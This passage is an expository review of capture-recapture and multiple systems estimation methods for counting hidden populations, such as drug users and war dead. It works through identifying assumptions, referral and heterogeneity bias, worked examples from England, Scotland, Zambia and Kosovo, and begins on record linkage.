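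Lists 1, 2 and 3 have 105, 90 and 75 people. Lists 1 and 2 share 30 people, lists 1 and 3 share 25, and lists 2 and 3 share 20. The basic two-list formula gives totals of 315, 315 and 338 for these three pairs. All three are little more than half of 605, because every pair of lists overlaps more than independent lists would. Similar estimates from different pairs are therefore no evidence that the lists are independent.

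The figure of 605 also depends on the assumption that the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 is the same for people on list 3 and people not on it. Among people on list 3, the ratio is 10 × 40 / (15 × 10), or about 2.67. If the ratio among people not on list 3 is half as large, 200 people are missing and the total is 405. If it is twice as large, 800 are missing and the total is 1,005. All three totals fit the seven counts perfectly.

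The estimate is also subject to chance variation. The variance of the logarithm of the estimated n₀₀₀ is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the seven counts, here about 0.38. The 95 percent interval for the number missed therefore runs from about 120 to about 1,340. It is this wide mostly because three of the counts are 15 or less.

More lists do not remove the need for an assumption. Four lists give 15 counts, but the full model has 16 terms, and there is one term too many however many lists are used. The no-highest-order-interaction assumption sets the term that involves all the lists to zero. This identifying assumption links the recorded people to the unrecorded ones, and nobody can check it from the lists. It is usually justified on the grounds that complicated interactions are rarer than simple ones, but the statistician R. M. Cormack, quoted by Jones and colleagues, called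 it an "act of faith".

### Four answers for England

Jones and colleagues show how much this choice can matter, using records of people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine between April 2009 and March 2010. Their three lists covered people in community drug treatment, people arrested for drug possession and people on probation, and together included 192,551 people.

Of the people not in treatment, 4,491 were only on the arrest list, 14,038 only on the probation list and 349 on both. If arrest and probation were independent in this group, the lists would have missed 4,491 × 14,038 / 349, or about 180,600 people. But among people in treatment, the odds ratio between arrest and probation was about 4.07. The standard model assumes the same ratio for people outside treatment, so it multiplies 180,600 by 4.07 to get about 734,500 people missed and 927,000 in all.

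That would be 2.7 percent of people aged 15 to 64, and more than three times the government's published estimate. Jones and colleagues report that experts considered the higher figure infeasible and that data on treatment and drug-related deaths did not support it. Yet the usual statistical criteria would select the model that produced it. All the simpler models, which leave out at least one dependence between two lists, fit the counts badly.

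Three other models fit the data as perfectly as the standard one. Each allows all three lists to interact and instead assumes that two of the lists are independent among people not on the third.

| Assumption | People missed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 95,400 | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 180,600 | 373,200 |
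| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 211,500 | 404,000 |
| No interaction of all three lists | 734,500 | 927,000 |

The 95 percent intervals of the four totals do not overlap, because each interval covers only chance variation under its own assumption, and that variation is small with so many people on the lists. Adding a fourth list, of people in prison, made matters worse, as the best-fitting model then gave about 1.6 million.

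Jones and colleagues did not trust any of the four totals. The assumption behind the total of 373,200, for example, allows for referrals from the police and probation into treatment, but ignores that an arrest can lead to probation.

### How referral breaks the standard model

If three lists would otherwise be independent, referral from one to another causes no problem as long as it doesn't depend on the third list, because the standard model includes a term for dependence between two lists. Problems arise when two services both refer people to a third, or when the lists also depend on each other for other reasons.

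Jones and colleagues simulated referral from two services to a third in a population of 200,000 people, of whom the lists recorded 113,405 and missed 86,595. Lists 1 and 2 were independent, but the service behind list 1 referred 20 percent of its people to list 3, and the service behind list 2 referred 30 percent. Because people on both lists had two chances of referral, the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 was about 0.7 among people on list 3, but still 1 among everyone else. The standard model assumes the same odds ratio in both groups, so it estimated only 60,400 missing people, about 70 percent of the true number. The model that assumes lists 1 and 2 are independent among people not on list 3 estimated 85,500, which is close to the true number. That model was right for this pattern of referral, but a researcher could not have known that from the counts alone.

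A second simulation, again with 200,000 people, showed that a model can fit the people on the lists well and still give a poor estimate of the number on none. It combined two ordinary dependencies with referral from list 3 to list 1. A log-linear model needs eight terms to describe that combination, but seven counts can support only seven. Four models fitted the counts perfectly but gave wrong totals of about 153,000, 181,000, 307,000 and 877,000. The model that treats all the lists as independent fitted worst, but by luck it gave 199,900.

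Jones and colleagues also wrote a model directly in terms of the capture and referral probabilities they had used to create the data, and it gave an estimate of 199,800. With real lists, an analyst would have to learn from the services who refers whom. Jones and colleagues advise choosing lists with simple relationships. Failing that, they recommend that whoever matches the records note the source of each referral and the date each person joined each list, so that the analyst can remove people who were on a list only because of a referral.

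Jones, Welton and colleagues (2015), in *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited*, followed some of this advice in Bristol. They used three lists of people who injected drugs in 2011: 2,276 people in treatment, 285 who used a needle exchange and 418 assessed by a criminal justice team. Together the lists included 2,450 different people. Five models fitted equally well, with estimated totals ranging from 2,740 to 6,890.

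The researchers first removed from the treatment list everyone whom the criminal justice team had referred there. The same five models then gave estimates of 3,070 to 5,320. Next they removed people who were already in treatment when the year began, because long-term patients probably lead more settled lives and are less likely to appear on the other lists. This changed the estimates more, with ten of the eleven models they tried now giving between 2,320 and 2,770 and the eleventh giving 3,670.

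The models had become more consistent, but the simplest, which now fitted best, gave an estimate of 2,350, fewer than the 2,450 people already known by name. The final analysis therefore took account of age, sex and unstable housing, required the total to be at least the number of known people, and added data on drug-related deaths. It gave an estimate of 2,770, with a 95 percent interval from 2,570 to 3,110. The data on deaths are valuable because they provide evidence about the population's size that does not come from the overlap of the lists.

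### When the order of the lists matters

Log-linear models ignore the direction of referral between lists. Worthington, McCrea and colleagues (2021), in *How ideas from ecological capture-recapture models may inform multiple systems estimation analyses*, point out that the interactions in these models are symmetrical, so if being on list A makes a person more likely to be on list B, the reverse is also true. Real referrals often go only one way. For instance, a charity may pass people's details to the police while the police pass none to the charity.

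Schaller, Titman and McCrea (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Population Size Estimation from Multi-List Data*, model how people join lists over the year. Everyone starts on no list. A person joins list 2 at a rate λ₂, which becomes λ₂ × μ₁₂ if the person is already on list 1. A μ₁₂ above 1 means being on list 1 speeds up the move to list 2. From these rates the model calculates the probability of each capture history at the end of the year, and the analyst adjusts the rates until the probabilities match the counts. The method does not need dates for individual people.

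When the lists are independent, this model is mathematically equivalent to the log-linear one. In simulations with dependent lists, the two gave similar totals. The new model also requires that no interaction involve all the lists, so it does not solve the problem with the English data. Its advantage is that an analyst can rule out impossible moves.

Some moves between lists are impossible because a list is "absorbing", which means that people on it have left the population. A register of deaths is absorbing, since nobody enters treatment after dying. Suppose a city has 400 drug users, and 100 of them die halfway through the year. A clinic has registered 20 percent of all drug users by then, and 40 percent of the survivors by the end of the year. Its list contains 20 of the people who died and 120 of the 300 survivors, 140 in all. The basic formula gives 140 × 100 / 20 = 700, far above the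 true 400, because the people who died had only half a year to reach the clinic and the overlap is therefore too small.

Schaller and colleagues found the same overestimation in simulations with four lists. Their model removed most of the error, although it sometimes gave slightly low totals. A log-linear model also did fairly well if it always included a dependence between the death register and each of the other lists. On real records of first strokes in north-west England, with death certificates as one of five lists, their model gave totals between 777 and 816, while log-linear models gave about 1,000. Most of the 95 percent intervals overlapped, and nobody knows the true total.

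Lists can also have a fixed order. Schaller and colleagues give an example from the City of London, the small financial district at the centre of the capital, in 2018–2019. The criminal justice system had recorded 165 users of opiates or crack cocaine there and community treatment had recorded 23. Eleven people were on both lists, making 177 people in total. The basic formula gives 165 × 23 / 11 = 345. Schaller and colleagues split the treatment list into people who took part and people who had also left by the end of the year. Nobody can leave treatment without first taking part, so the model excludes that history. The best-fitting version gave an estimate of 421, with a 95 percent interval from 191 to 651.

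This interval easily includes 345, so the data are too few to show whether the order of the lists matters. The district had 8,765 residents, so 421 drug users would be about 48 per 1,000, roughly five times the official rate for England at the time. Possibly many of the 154 people known only to the criminal justice system did not live in the district. If so, the two lists cover different populations, and no model of how they depend on each other could correct for that.

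### Bracelets and a survey in Zambia

Researchers can also create their own lists, which gives them some control over dependence. *Estimating the Population Size of People Who Inject Drugs in 3 Cities* (Parmley, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that did this in Zambia between November 2021 and February 2022. Volunteers went to bars, streets and other places where people who inject drugs spend time, and gave a black bracelet to everyone who had injected in the past three months. A week later, different volunteers gave out white bracelets and asked whether people had received a black one.

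The third list was a survey that spread from person to person. The researchers gave a few well-connected people who injected drugs three coupons each to pass on to acquaintances. Everyone who came with a coupon and took part received three more to hand out. The interviewers asked each participant about both bracelets.

The estimates come from a model that allows for several hidden groups with different capture probabilities. Here they are with their 95 percent intervals.

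| City | Black bracelets | White bracelets | Both | Estimate from bracelets | Estimate with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livingstone | 383 | 411 | 99 | 1,550 (870–1,930) | 2,620 (1,510–4,680) |
| Lusaka | 548 | 597 | 209 | 1,510 (1,030–2,070) | 2,320 (1,690–10,740) |
| Ndola | 428 | 432 | 44 | 4,030 (960–5,480) | 3,350 (2,820–3,930) |

Including the survey raised the estimate by more than half in Livingstone and Lusaka. The reason is clearest in Lusaka, where 936 people had at least one bracelet, but only 18 of the 349 people in the survey did. Treating everyone with a bracelet as one list and the survey as the other, the basic formula gives 936 × 349 / 18, or about 18,000 people. The same formula gives fewer than 1,600 when the two lists are the two colours of bracelet. That is likely to be too low, because volunteers who visit bars and parks in two different weeks probably meet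 many of the same people both times. The 18,000 could be too high if the coupons circulated mainly among people who avoid such places. The model's estimate of 2,320 is much closer to the lower figure, but the upper end of its interval, 10,740, gives a better idea of how uncertain the population size is.

Parmley and colleagues also used a method based only on the survey, which estimates the population from how recruitment spread and how many other people who inject drugs each participant knew. It gave 360 people in Livingstone and 760 in Ndola. Both estimates are impossibly low, because volunteers had already given bracelets to 695 different people in Livingstone and 816 in Ndola. The team still combined this method with the three-list estimates, giving the three-list estimates somewhat more weight. The final figures were 1,200 for Livingstone, 3,700 for Lusaka and 2,200 for Ndola. For Livingstone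 and Ndola, the three-list estimates seem more reliable.

### The official estimates for England and Scotland

England still uses capture–recapture. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Estimates of opiate and crack use in England 2022 to 2023* (2025) put the number of people using opiates, crack cocaine or both at 310,718, with a 95 percent interval from 298,138 to 326,648. That is 8.5 in every 1,000 people aged 15 to 64.

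The department's three lists are community drug treatment, the criminal justice system and drug-related deaths. The criminal justice list combines records from the police, offender assessments and drug treatment in prisons. Merging sources that depend heavily on each other is an old way to handle dependence, because dependence within a single list does not bias the estimate. The list of deaths is absorbing, meaning that people on it cannot later enter another list, so the warning from Schaller and colleagues applies to it. The English model includes interactions between lists, which can correct for some of the dependence between them, but the department's summary of its method does not specify which interactions.

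The department changed the model for this edition. It left out data from 2020–2021 and 2021–2022, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted services, and fitted the model to the two years before and the year after. It also modelled London separately, because the treatment and criminal justice lists overlap differently there than in the rest of England.

These changes make it hard to know whether drug use has fallen. The previous edition, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities' *Estimates of opiate and crack use in England 2016 to 2020*, gave 341,032 people for 2019–2020, about 30,000 more than the new edition. London accounts for almost 24,000 of the difference, since its estimate fell from 66,953 to 43,318. The department warns against comparing the two editions. An earlier change of method had raised the estimate for 2016–2017 from 313,971 to 324,840 without any change in actual drug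 use. The published interval extends about 13,000 below the estimate and 16,000 above it, so a change of model can shift the estimate about as much as the chance variation that the interval covers.

Scotland no longer uses capture–recapture to count drug users. Public Health Scotland's *Estimated Prevalence of Opioid Dependence in Scotland 2014/15 to 2019/20* (2024) gives two reasons. Some of the data sets behind the old estimates were no longer available, and researchers, including Jones and colleagues in the Bristol study, had described limitations of the method. Hayley Jones, that study's lead author, also developed the replacement, according to Public Health Scotland's *Prevalence of problematic drug use in Scotland*.

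The new method starts with everyone prescribed methadone or a similar treatment in the current year or the four years before, a group of 34,933 people in 2019/20. It then uses opioid-related deaths and hospital admissions for overdose to estimate how many other people are dependent on opioids. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 2 percent of the known group die of an opioid overdose in a year when they are not in treatment. If dependent people outside the group die at the same rate, and 240 of them die of an overdose in a year, there should be about 240 / 0.02 = 12,000 of them in total.

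This is a form of the multiplier method, which divides the number of people in some subgroup by the share of the population that belongs to it. Flynn and Gustafson (2025), in *Leveraging Relational Evidence*, describe the method as a common alternative to capture–recapture but warn that it is sensitive to errors in both the count and the share. They agree with Jones and colleagues that interaction terms are an inadequate remedy when services refer people to each other.

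The most important identifying assumption of the Scottish method is that unknown people die or overdose at the same rate as known people of the same age group and sex who are not in treatment. For 2019/20 the method gave a total of 47,100 people, about 12,200 of them unknown. If the unknown people were one and a half times as likely to die or overdose as assumed, there would be only about 8,100 of them, and the total would be about 43,000, well below the published interval of 45,700 to 48,600. The method also assumes that only people dependent on opioids have these deaths and overdose admissions, that the prescription records include everyone in treatment, and that hardly anyone in the known group has stopped using opioids for good.

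Public Health Scotland's *Estimated prevalence of opioid dependence in Scotland* (2026) gives the latest estimate, which is 43,600 people aged 15 to 69 with opioid dependence in 2023/24 (95 percent interval 42,000 to 45,400). It is not comparable with the English figure, which also counts people who use only crack cocaine. About 78 percent of these people had received treatment in the previous five years, so the model adds only about 9,600 people to those in the prescription records.

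Deaths and hospital admissions each provide an estimate of the size of the unknown group. Public Health Scotland's *Estimated Prevalence of Opioid Dependence in Scotland 2014/15 to 2022/23* (2025) reports that the two estimates broadly agreed up to 2021/22 but diverged in 2022/23. The agency warned that its interval for that year, 41,900 to 45,100, understated the uncertainty. Even if the two estimates had agreed, they could both have been wrong, because unknown people could differ from known ones in their risk of both death and overdose.

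## Individuals who are harder to record than others

Two lists can share too many people even when neither service refers anyone to the other. A town might have 400 drug users, of whom 100 sleep on the street and 300 live in ordinary housing. Each person on the street has an 80 percent chance of being in the police file and the same chance of being in a clinic's file. For each person in housing, both chances are 10 percent. For any one person, being in one file doesn't change the chance of being in the other.

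| | People | Police file | Clinic file | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the street | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 4 |
| In housing | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 243 |
| All | 400 | 110 | 110 | 67 | 247 |

The basic formula gives 110 × 110 / 67, or about 181 people. The two files list 153 different people, so the estimate accounts for only about 28 of the 247 missing from both.

The files overlap so much because both services are more likely to record people who sleep on the street. These people make up most of the police file, so 61 percent of those in it are also in the clinic's file, compared with 27.5 percent of all drug users in the town. The odds ratio between the files is about 9. Referrals from the police to the clinic could have produced the same counts, and nobody could tell from the files which explanation was right.

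Adding a third list with the same chances of recording each person would not solve the problem. The standard log-linear model, which assumes no three-way interaction among the lists, would then estimate about 468 people, an error in the other direction.

### The size of the error

Write p₁ and p₂ for one person's chances of being on the two lists, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ for the averages of these chances over all N people. The lists then have about N·p̄₁ and N·p̄₂ members. The expected overlap is the sum of p₁ × p₂ over everyone, which is N times the average of the product. That average equals p̄₁·p̄₂ plus the covariance of p₁ and p₂, a measure of how far the two chances rise and fall together. Putting all this into the basic formula gives

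N̂ ≈ (N·p̄₁)(N·p̄₂) / [N(p̄₁·p̄₂ + cov(p₁, p₂))] = N·p̄₁·p̄₂ / (p̄₁·p̄₂ + cov(p₁, p₂))

In the town, both averages are 0.275, so their product is about 0.076. Adding the covariance of about 0.092 gives about 0.168, so the estimate is 0.076 / 0.168, or 45 percent, of the true number.

The error disappears when the covariance is zero, even if people's chances differ greatly. Suppose interviewers replaced the clinic's file with a random sample of 110 of the 400 drug users. About 30 of the 110 would be in the police file, and the formula would give about 400. The police would still find some people far more easily than others, but the interviewers would be equally likely to pick anyone.

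If people who are likely to be on one list are unlikely to be on the other, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. Das, Kennedy and Jewell give an example in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*. People in one region have a 90 percent chance of being on list 1 and a 10 percent chance of being on list 2, and the chances are reversed in a second region. With 200 people in each region, each list has 200 members, but only 36 people are on both, so the formula gives about 1,111 people instead of 400.

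Underestimation seems to be the more common result. *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014), which re-examines a count of black bears in Michigan, describes differences between individuals as a frequent cause of underestimates in such studies.

### Using what the lists record about each person

If both files record where people live, an analyst can stratify, which means applying the formula to each group separately. Sekar and Deming were already working with separate groups in 1949. In the town, stratification gives the correct numbers, 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 people on the street and 30 × 30 / 3 = 300 in housing. The analyst must assume that, within each group, people's chances of appearing on one list are uncorrelated with their chances of appearing on the other.

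Dividing people into groups makes the estimate less precise. The figure of 300 depends on an overlap of three people, and for the same counts Chapman's formula gives 239 with a standard error of 94. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) point out in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* that finer groups make this worse. Five age groups, two sexes and 20 districts make 200 groups, which is more than the number of people in the two files.

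Analysts can use regression instead of splitting the data. In 1989, Richard Huggins proposed modeling each person's capture probability as a function of covariates, recorded characteristics such as age or address. A typical model assumes that the logarithm of the odds of being on a list changes linearly with age. The analyst fits the model to the recorded people and calculates, for each, the probability γ of being on at least one list. Each recorded person then counts as 1/γ people in the population estimate.

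In the town, γ is 0.96 on the street and 0.19 in housing. Each of the 96 recorded people on the street therefore counts as 1.04 people, and each of the 57 in housing as 5.26, which again gives totals of 100 and 300 people. The model must also have the right shape. If it assumes a straight-line relationship with age, but services miss the youngest and oldest drug users and find those in between, it will give wrong values of γ.

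Machine learning can find more complicated patterns without a formula chosen in advance. For recorded people with given characteristics, an algorithm predicts the share on list 1 (q₁), on list 2 (q₂) and on both (q₁₂). If the two lists are independent among people with those characteristics, then

γ = q₁₂ / (q₁ × q₂)

Such algorithms smooth over differences between similar people, and small errors in q₁₂ have large effects. Of the 57 recorded people in housing, 30 are on each list and 3 are on both. If the algorithm predicts 30.5 on each and 4 on both, the estimate for the group falls from 300 to 30.5² / 4, or about 233.

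The estimator that Das, Kennedy and Jewell developed corrects for this by comparing the predictions with the lists. In this example it multiplies 233 by

30/30.5 + 30/30.5 − 3/4 ≈ 1.22

which gives about 283. With perfect predictions the factor would be 1 + 1 − 1, and nothing would change. The error that remains depends on products of the prediction errors, so errors of about 10 percent leave one of about 1 percent. Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust, because a poor prediction of one quantity does less harm if the predictions of the others are good. The correction protects only against poor predictions. If the lists are still dependent among people with the same characteristics, the estimate will be wrong however good the algorithm is.

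*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) extended the approach to more than two lists. For instance, if an analyst assumes that two of five lists are independent among people with the same characteristics who are on none of the other three, they can estimate the total without assuming anything about how the other three lists relate to each other. The approach also requires fewer capture histories to be observed. A log-linear model of all five lists requires people with each of the 31 possible capture histories, while a model of three lists among people missed by the other two requires only seven.

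In simulations with 10,000 people, of whom the lists recorded about 7,000, the proposed estimator did better than inserting the predictions directly into the formula, especially when the predictions were poor. But its estimates varied a lot between simulations when the prediction errors were large.

All these methods need the covariates, but records of hidden populations often lack them. Dulce Rubio and colleagues therefore adapted the estimator to records with missing covariates and applied it to deaths in Gaza. They assume that whether an entry is missing may depend on the rest of the record, but not on the missing value itself. This assumption would fail if, for example, people without a fixed address were most likely to have the address left blank.

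### Estimates without covariates

Some lists record little beyond an identity, but show how often each individual turned up. Anne Chao used such counts in 1987 to derive a minimum for the number of individuals missed. If f₁ individuals appear exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the number who never appear, f₀, is at least

f₁² / (2f₂)

The derivation assumes that each person's records arrive at random at some rate λ, such as two arrests a year. The chances of zero, one and two arrests in a year are then e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. If everyone has the same rate, f₁²/(2f₂) equals f₀, apart from chance variation. If the rates differ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that f₀ is larger.

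Suppose 200 people average two arrests a year and 800 people average one every five years. In one year, about 185 people are arrested once and 67 twice, so Chao's formula puts the number never arrested at 255 or more. The true number is about 682. The bound is correct, but someone who reads it as an estimate will conclude that there are 573 people instead of 1,000. The same reasoning explains the estimate of 181 for the town, because the basic two-list formula also gives a lower bound when each person is as likely to appear on one list as on the other.

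Chlebicki and Beręsewicz (2025) present *singleRcapture*, software for such calculations that includes a version of Chao's formula with covariates. They warn that a first record can prevent a second, as when an arrest leads to prison, and that this can push the supposed minimum above the true number. For example, if 400 people average one arrest a year, about 147 are not arrested that year. If prison stops half of those who would have had further arrests from having any, the number arrested once (f₁) rises to 200 and the number arrested twice (f₂) falls to about 37. The formula then gives a "lower bound" of about 544 people not arrested, well above the true 147. The package therefore includes models that allow for extra people with a single record.

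Latent-class models aim for the total itself. They assume that the population consists of several groups, that the lists are independent within each group, and that nobody knows who belongs to which. If the town had three files and the analyst knew nothing about housing, a model with two groups would calculate the share of people with the history 110 as

0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.039

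or about 15.5 of the 400. The analyst looks for the group sizes and capture probabilities that best reproduce all the counts. The number of groups is also unknown. Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Bayesian Population Size Estimation Using Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, introduced a widely discussed version that adjusts its own complexity, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between separate models with two, three or more groups.

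*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) proves that the counts determine the total in a latent-class model only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups. The town with two groups would therefore need four lists. With fewer lists, two different sets of groups can produce the same capture histories among recorded people but different numbers of unrecorded people. Manrique-Vallier's method allows many groups, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues found in simulations that the lack of a guarantee that the counts determine the total matters in practice.

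### Identical counts, different totals

The difficulty also arises outside latent-class models. In *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, Huggins (2001) examined models in which capture probabilities vary at random between individuals. He found that the population size is not identifiable without further conditions, meaning that different population sizes can lead to the same pattern in the data.

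Huggins considered whether requiring that no individual is almost impossible to catch would be enough to determine population size, but it is not. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes, so even a very large sample can't settle which model is right.

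*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example of two populations, each trapped on six occasions, in which every animal has at least a 5 percent chance of being caught at least once. In the first population, the capture probabilities on each occasion are spread evenly between about 0.01 and 0.76. The second consists of three groups, with probabilities of about 0.16, 0.45 and 0.69. Among the animals caught, the proportions caught once, twice and so on up to six times are exactly the same in both populations. Yet for every 100 animals caught, the first population has 22 that were never caught and the second has 15.

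Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) answered in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* that the problem does not arise if the analyst assumes one family of models. They proved, for example, that three occasions are enough if the capture probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a population made up of groups, there must be at least twice as many occasions as groups.

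In a reply printed with their article, Link accepts the proof but shows that it helps little. With four occasions, both a beta distribution and a model with two groups satisfy the conditions. But if three quarters of the animals have a capture probability of 1/4 and the rest have a probability of 3/4, the numbers caught once, twice, three times and four times are in the ratio 28:18:12:7, and one beta distribution gives the same ratio. With 650 animals caught, the two models compare as follows.

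| Model | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 280 | 180 | 120 | 70 | 203 | 853 |
| Beta distribution | 280 | 180 | 120 | 70 | 630 | 1,280 |

The beta distribution includes many animals that are very hard to catch, and these account for most of the difference. The models fit equally well, so no test of fit can distinguish them, and catching 65,000 animals instead of 650 would only reproduce the ratio more exactly. Knowing that the total is identifiable within each family therefore doesn't help an analyst who tries both and keeps the better-fitting one.

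Holzmann and colleagues suggested that an analyst unwilling to assume any family of distributions might prefer a nonparametric method, such as the jackknife estimator of Kenneth Burnham and Scott Overton. Link objects that this method also makes assumptions, though less visible ones. With many occasions, it amounts to drawing a smooth curve through the numbers of animals caught once, twice, three times and so on, and extending it back to zero captures. The estimator's conditions rule out populations made up of a few groups, as well as most beta distributions, and it is hard to think of a biological reason for excluding them.

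Individuals with no chance of being recorded, like the rats that never enter a trap, are an extreme case. If the town had another 1,000 drug users who could not be recorded, both files, and so the estimate, would be the same. Chlebicki and Beręsewicz therefore advise reading such an estimate as the number of people who could have appeared in the data.

People with a very small chance of being recorded can make population estimates unreliable. Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 people if they are recorded and as none if they aren't. In *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) calculate the resulting error for an idealised case in which the analyst knows every recorded person's chance of being on at least one list. For a population of 1,000 people who all have at least a 10 percent chance, the typical error is at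 most about 95. If the minimum chance is 1 percent, the error can reach about 315, and if it is 0.1 percent, about 1,000. If the chances are spread evenly down to zero, the expected squared error is infinite.

Johndrow and colleagues propose estimating only the number of people whose chance of being recorded exceeds some threshold. This estimate is more stable than an estimate of the whole population, and sometimes closer to the true total. It is a sensible target for biologists who want to compare one year with the next, but much less useful to someone concerned about the people who are best at staying hidden.

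### Stating the assumption and varying it

The no-interaction assumption of log-linear models is only one possible identifying assumption. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) treats such assumptions generally and shows how a single equation linking the probability of the history 000 to the probabilities of the other histories can determine the population size.

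Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that analysts should state the identifying assumption separately from the rest of the model. The data can show whether the part of the model that describes the recorded people is wrong, but only knowledge of how the lists were compiled can justify the identifying assumption. Analysts often compare several models without noticing that they have changed both parts at once. If no identifying assumption is defensible, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

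Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use the civilians killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999 as an example. Four lists named 4,400 of them. Three lists came from interviews with refugees by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, and the fourth came from exhumations. The original analysis assumed no four-way interaction among the lists. Applying that assumption to the counts, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues estimate a total of 16,941 killed, with a 95 percent interval from 5,304 to 28,579. With four lists, the assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and it is hard to say what facts about Kosovo would make it true or false.

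Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer to assume that the ABA and Human Rights Watch lists are independent. The two organisations interviewed refugees in similar places, and neither tried to seek out or avoid the other's witnesses. The ABA list has 1,528 names and the Human Rights Watch list has 685, with 108 names on both. The basic formula then gives 1,528 × 685 / 108, or 9,691, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308.

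This assumption is easier to discuss, but the argument for it mostly concerns whether one list influenced the other, which is a separate problem from some victims being more likely to be recorded than others. A victim with many surviving relatives was probably more likely to be named to both organisations, which would make the estimate of 9,691 too low. Human Rights Watch also chose where to interview partly based on reports of abuses, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the lists overlap more.

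They therefore carried out a sensitivity analysis, repeating the estimate under a range of plausible departures from the assumption. For two lists, this means trying different odds ratios.

| Odds ratio between the two lists | Estimated deaths | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 9,691 | 8,074–11,308 |
| 1.11 | 10,534 | 8,738–12,330 |
| 1.25 | 11,588 | 9,568–13,607 |
| 1.43 | 12,942 | 10,636–15,249 |

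The estimate of 16,941, which assumes no four-way interaction among the lists, would require an odds ratio of almost 2, which Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues consider a large dependence. The range from 9,691 to 12,942 reflects the uncertainty better than any single row. It still depends on a judgement that the odds ratio could not be much higher than 1.43, but the town at the start had an odds ratio of 9 without any contact between the services.

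Dulce Rubio and Kennedy offer a similar analysis for models with covariates. The analyst chooses a limit δ for the highest-order interaction, and the number of unrecorded people in each group can then be anything from e^−δ to e^δ times the original estimate. If δ is 0.2, an estimate of 240 unrecorded people becomes a range from about 196 to 293.

### How good the covariates have to be

Supporters of these methods reply that an assumption nobody can test may still be reasonable. Das, Kennedy and Jewell compare the use of covariates to the way medical researchers adjust for differences between patients when they can't run an experiment. Those researchers also have to assume they have measured the differences that matter, and people still learn from their studies. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy add that an analyst who doubts the assumption can measure more characteristics or find more lists.

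Link largely agrees with the first of these remedies and recommends looking for the causes of unequal chances of being recorded and adjusting for them. The disagreement is about how often the records contain those causes. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy themselves call the assumption that two lists are independent given the covariates a strict one, because it implies that the analyst can measure every relevant variable.

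The example of the town shows how demanding this can be. Suppose both files make the same errors in recording housing and put a certain share of each group in the wrong category. Adding the estimates for the two categories gives these totals.

| Share of people in the right category | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| No information on housing | 181 |
| 80% | 200 |
| 95% | 273 |
| 99% | 357 |
| 100% | 400 |

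Even if 5 percent of people are misclassified, the estimate is almost a third too low, because the few easy-to-find people placed in the hard-to-find category account for much of its overlap between lists. The gap between an 80 and a 10 percent chance of being recorded is extreme, and a rough covariate would do less badly if the gap were smaller. But a covariate that plainly improves an estimate can still leave most of the error.

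With more than two lists, an analyst can partly check the assumption that pairs of lists are independent given the covariates. Each pair assumed to be independent provides its own estimate, and a clear disagreement between the estimates means that at least one of the assumptions is false. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the estimates can be too low.

The more important benefit of extra lists is that they may leave fewer people unrecorded, so errors in the model matter less. If the lists contain 900 people and the model adds 100 when it should add 200, the estimate is 1,000 and the true total is 1,100. If the lists contain 100 people and the model adds 900 when it should add 1,800, the estimate is still 1,000 but the true total is 1,900.

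## Matching records of the dead: estimates of war deaths

The estimates so far treat the overlap between lists as known. For people killed in a war, researchers first have to work out the overlap from names, dates and places, many of them wrong or missing. Suppose one organisation has a record of Juan Pérez Quispe, aged 34, killed in a village in May 1984, and another has Juan Peres Quispe, about 35, killed there in June. If the records describe one man, he is on both lists, and the estimated total is lower than if they describe two men who are each on only one list.

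### Comparing, scoring and grouping records

Record linkage is easiest when both lists include an identity number, but mismatches can still occur. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict*, a study of Palestinian refugees in Gaza, used identity numbers to match antenatal records to the health ministry's lists of deaths. According to the study, data entry errors in either system could have caused mismatches.

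Many lists of war dead have no identification numbers, so analysts compare other details. Because two lists of 10,000 names make 100 million possible pairs, software usually compares only pairs that share something, such as the province and year of death. This step, called blocking, misses a true match if one of the records has the wrong province, so analysts often repeat it with a different rule, such as requiring the same surname.

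The next step is to score each pair of records. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard theory for this in 1969. For each detail, the analyst estimates how often it agrees when two records describe the same person and how often when they describe different people.

| Detail | Agrees if same person | Agrees if different people | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
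| Surname | 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.10 |
| First name | 90% | 3% | 30 | 0.10 |
| Village | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.21 |
| Month of death | 70% | 2% | 35 | 0.31 |

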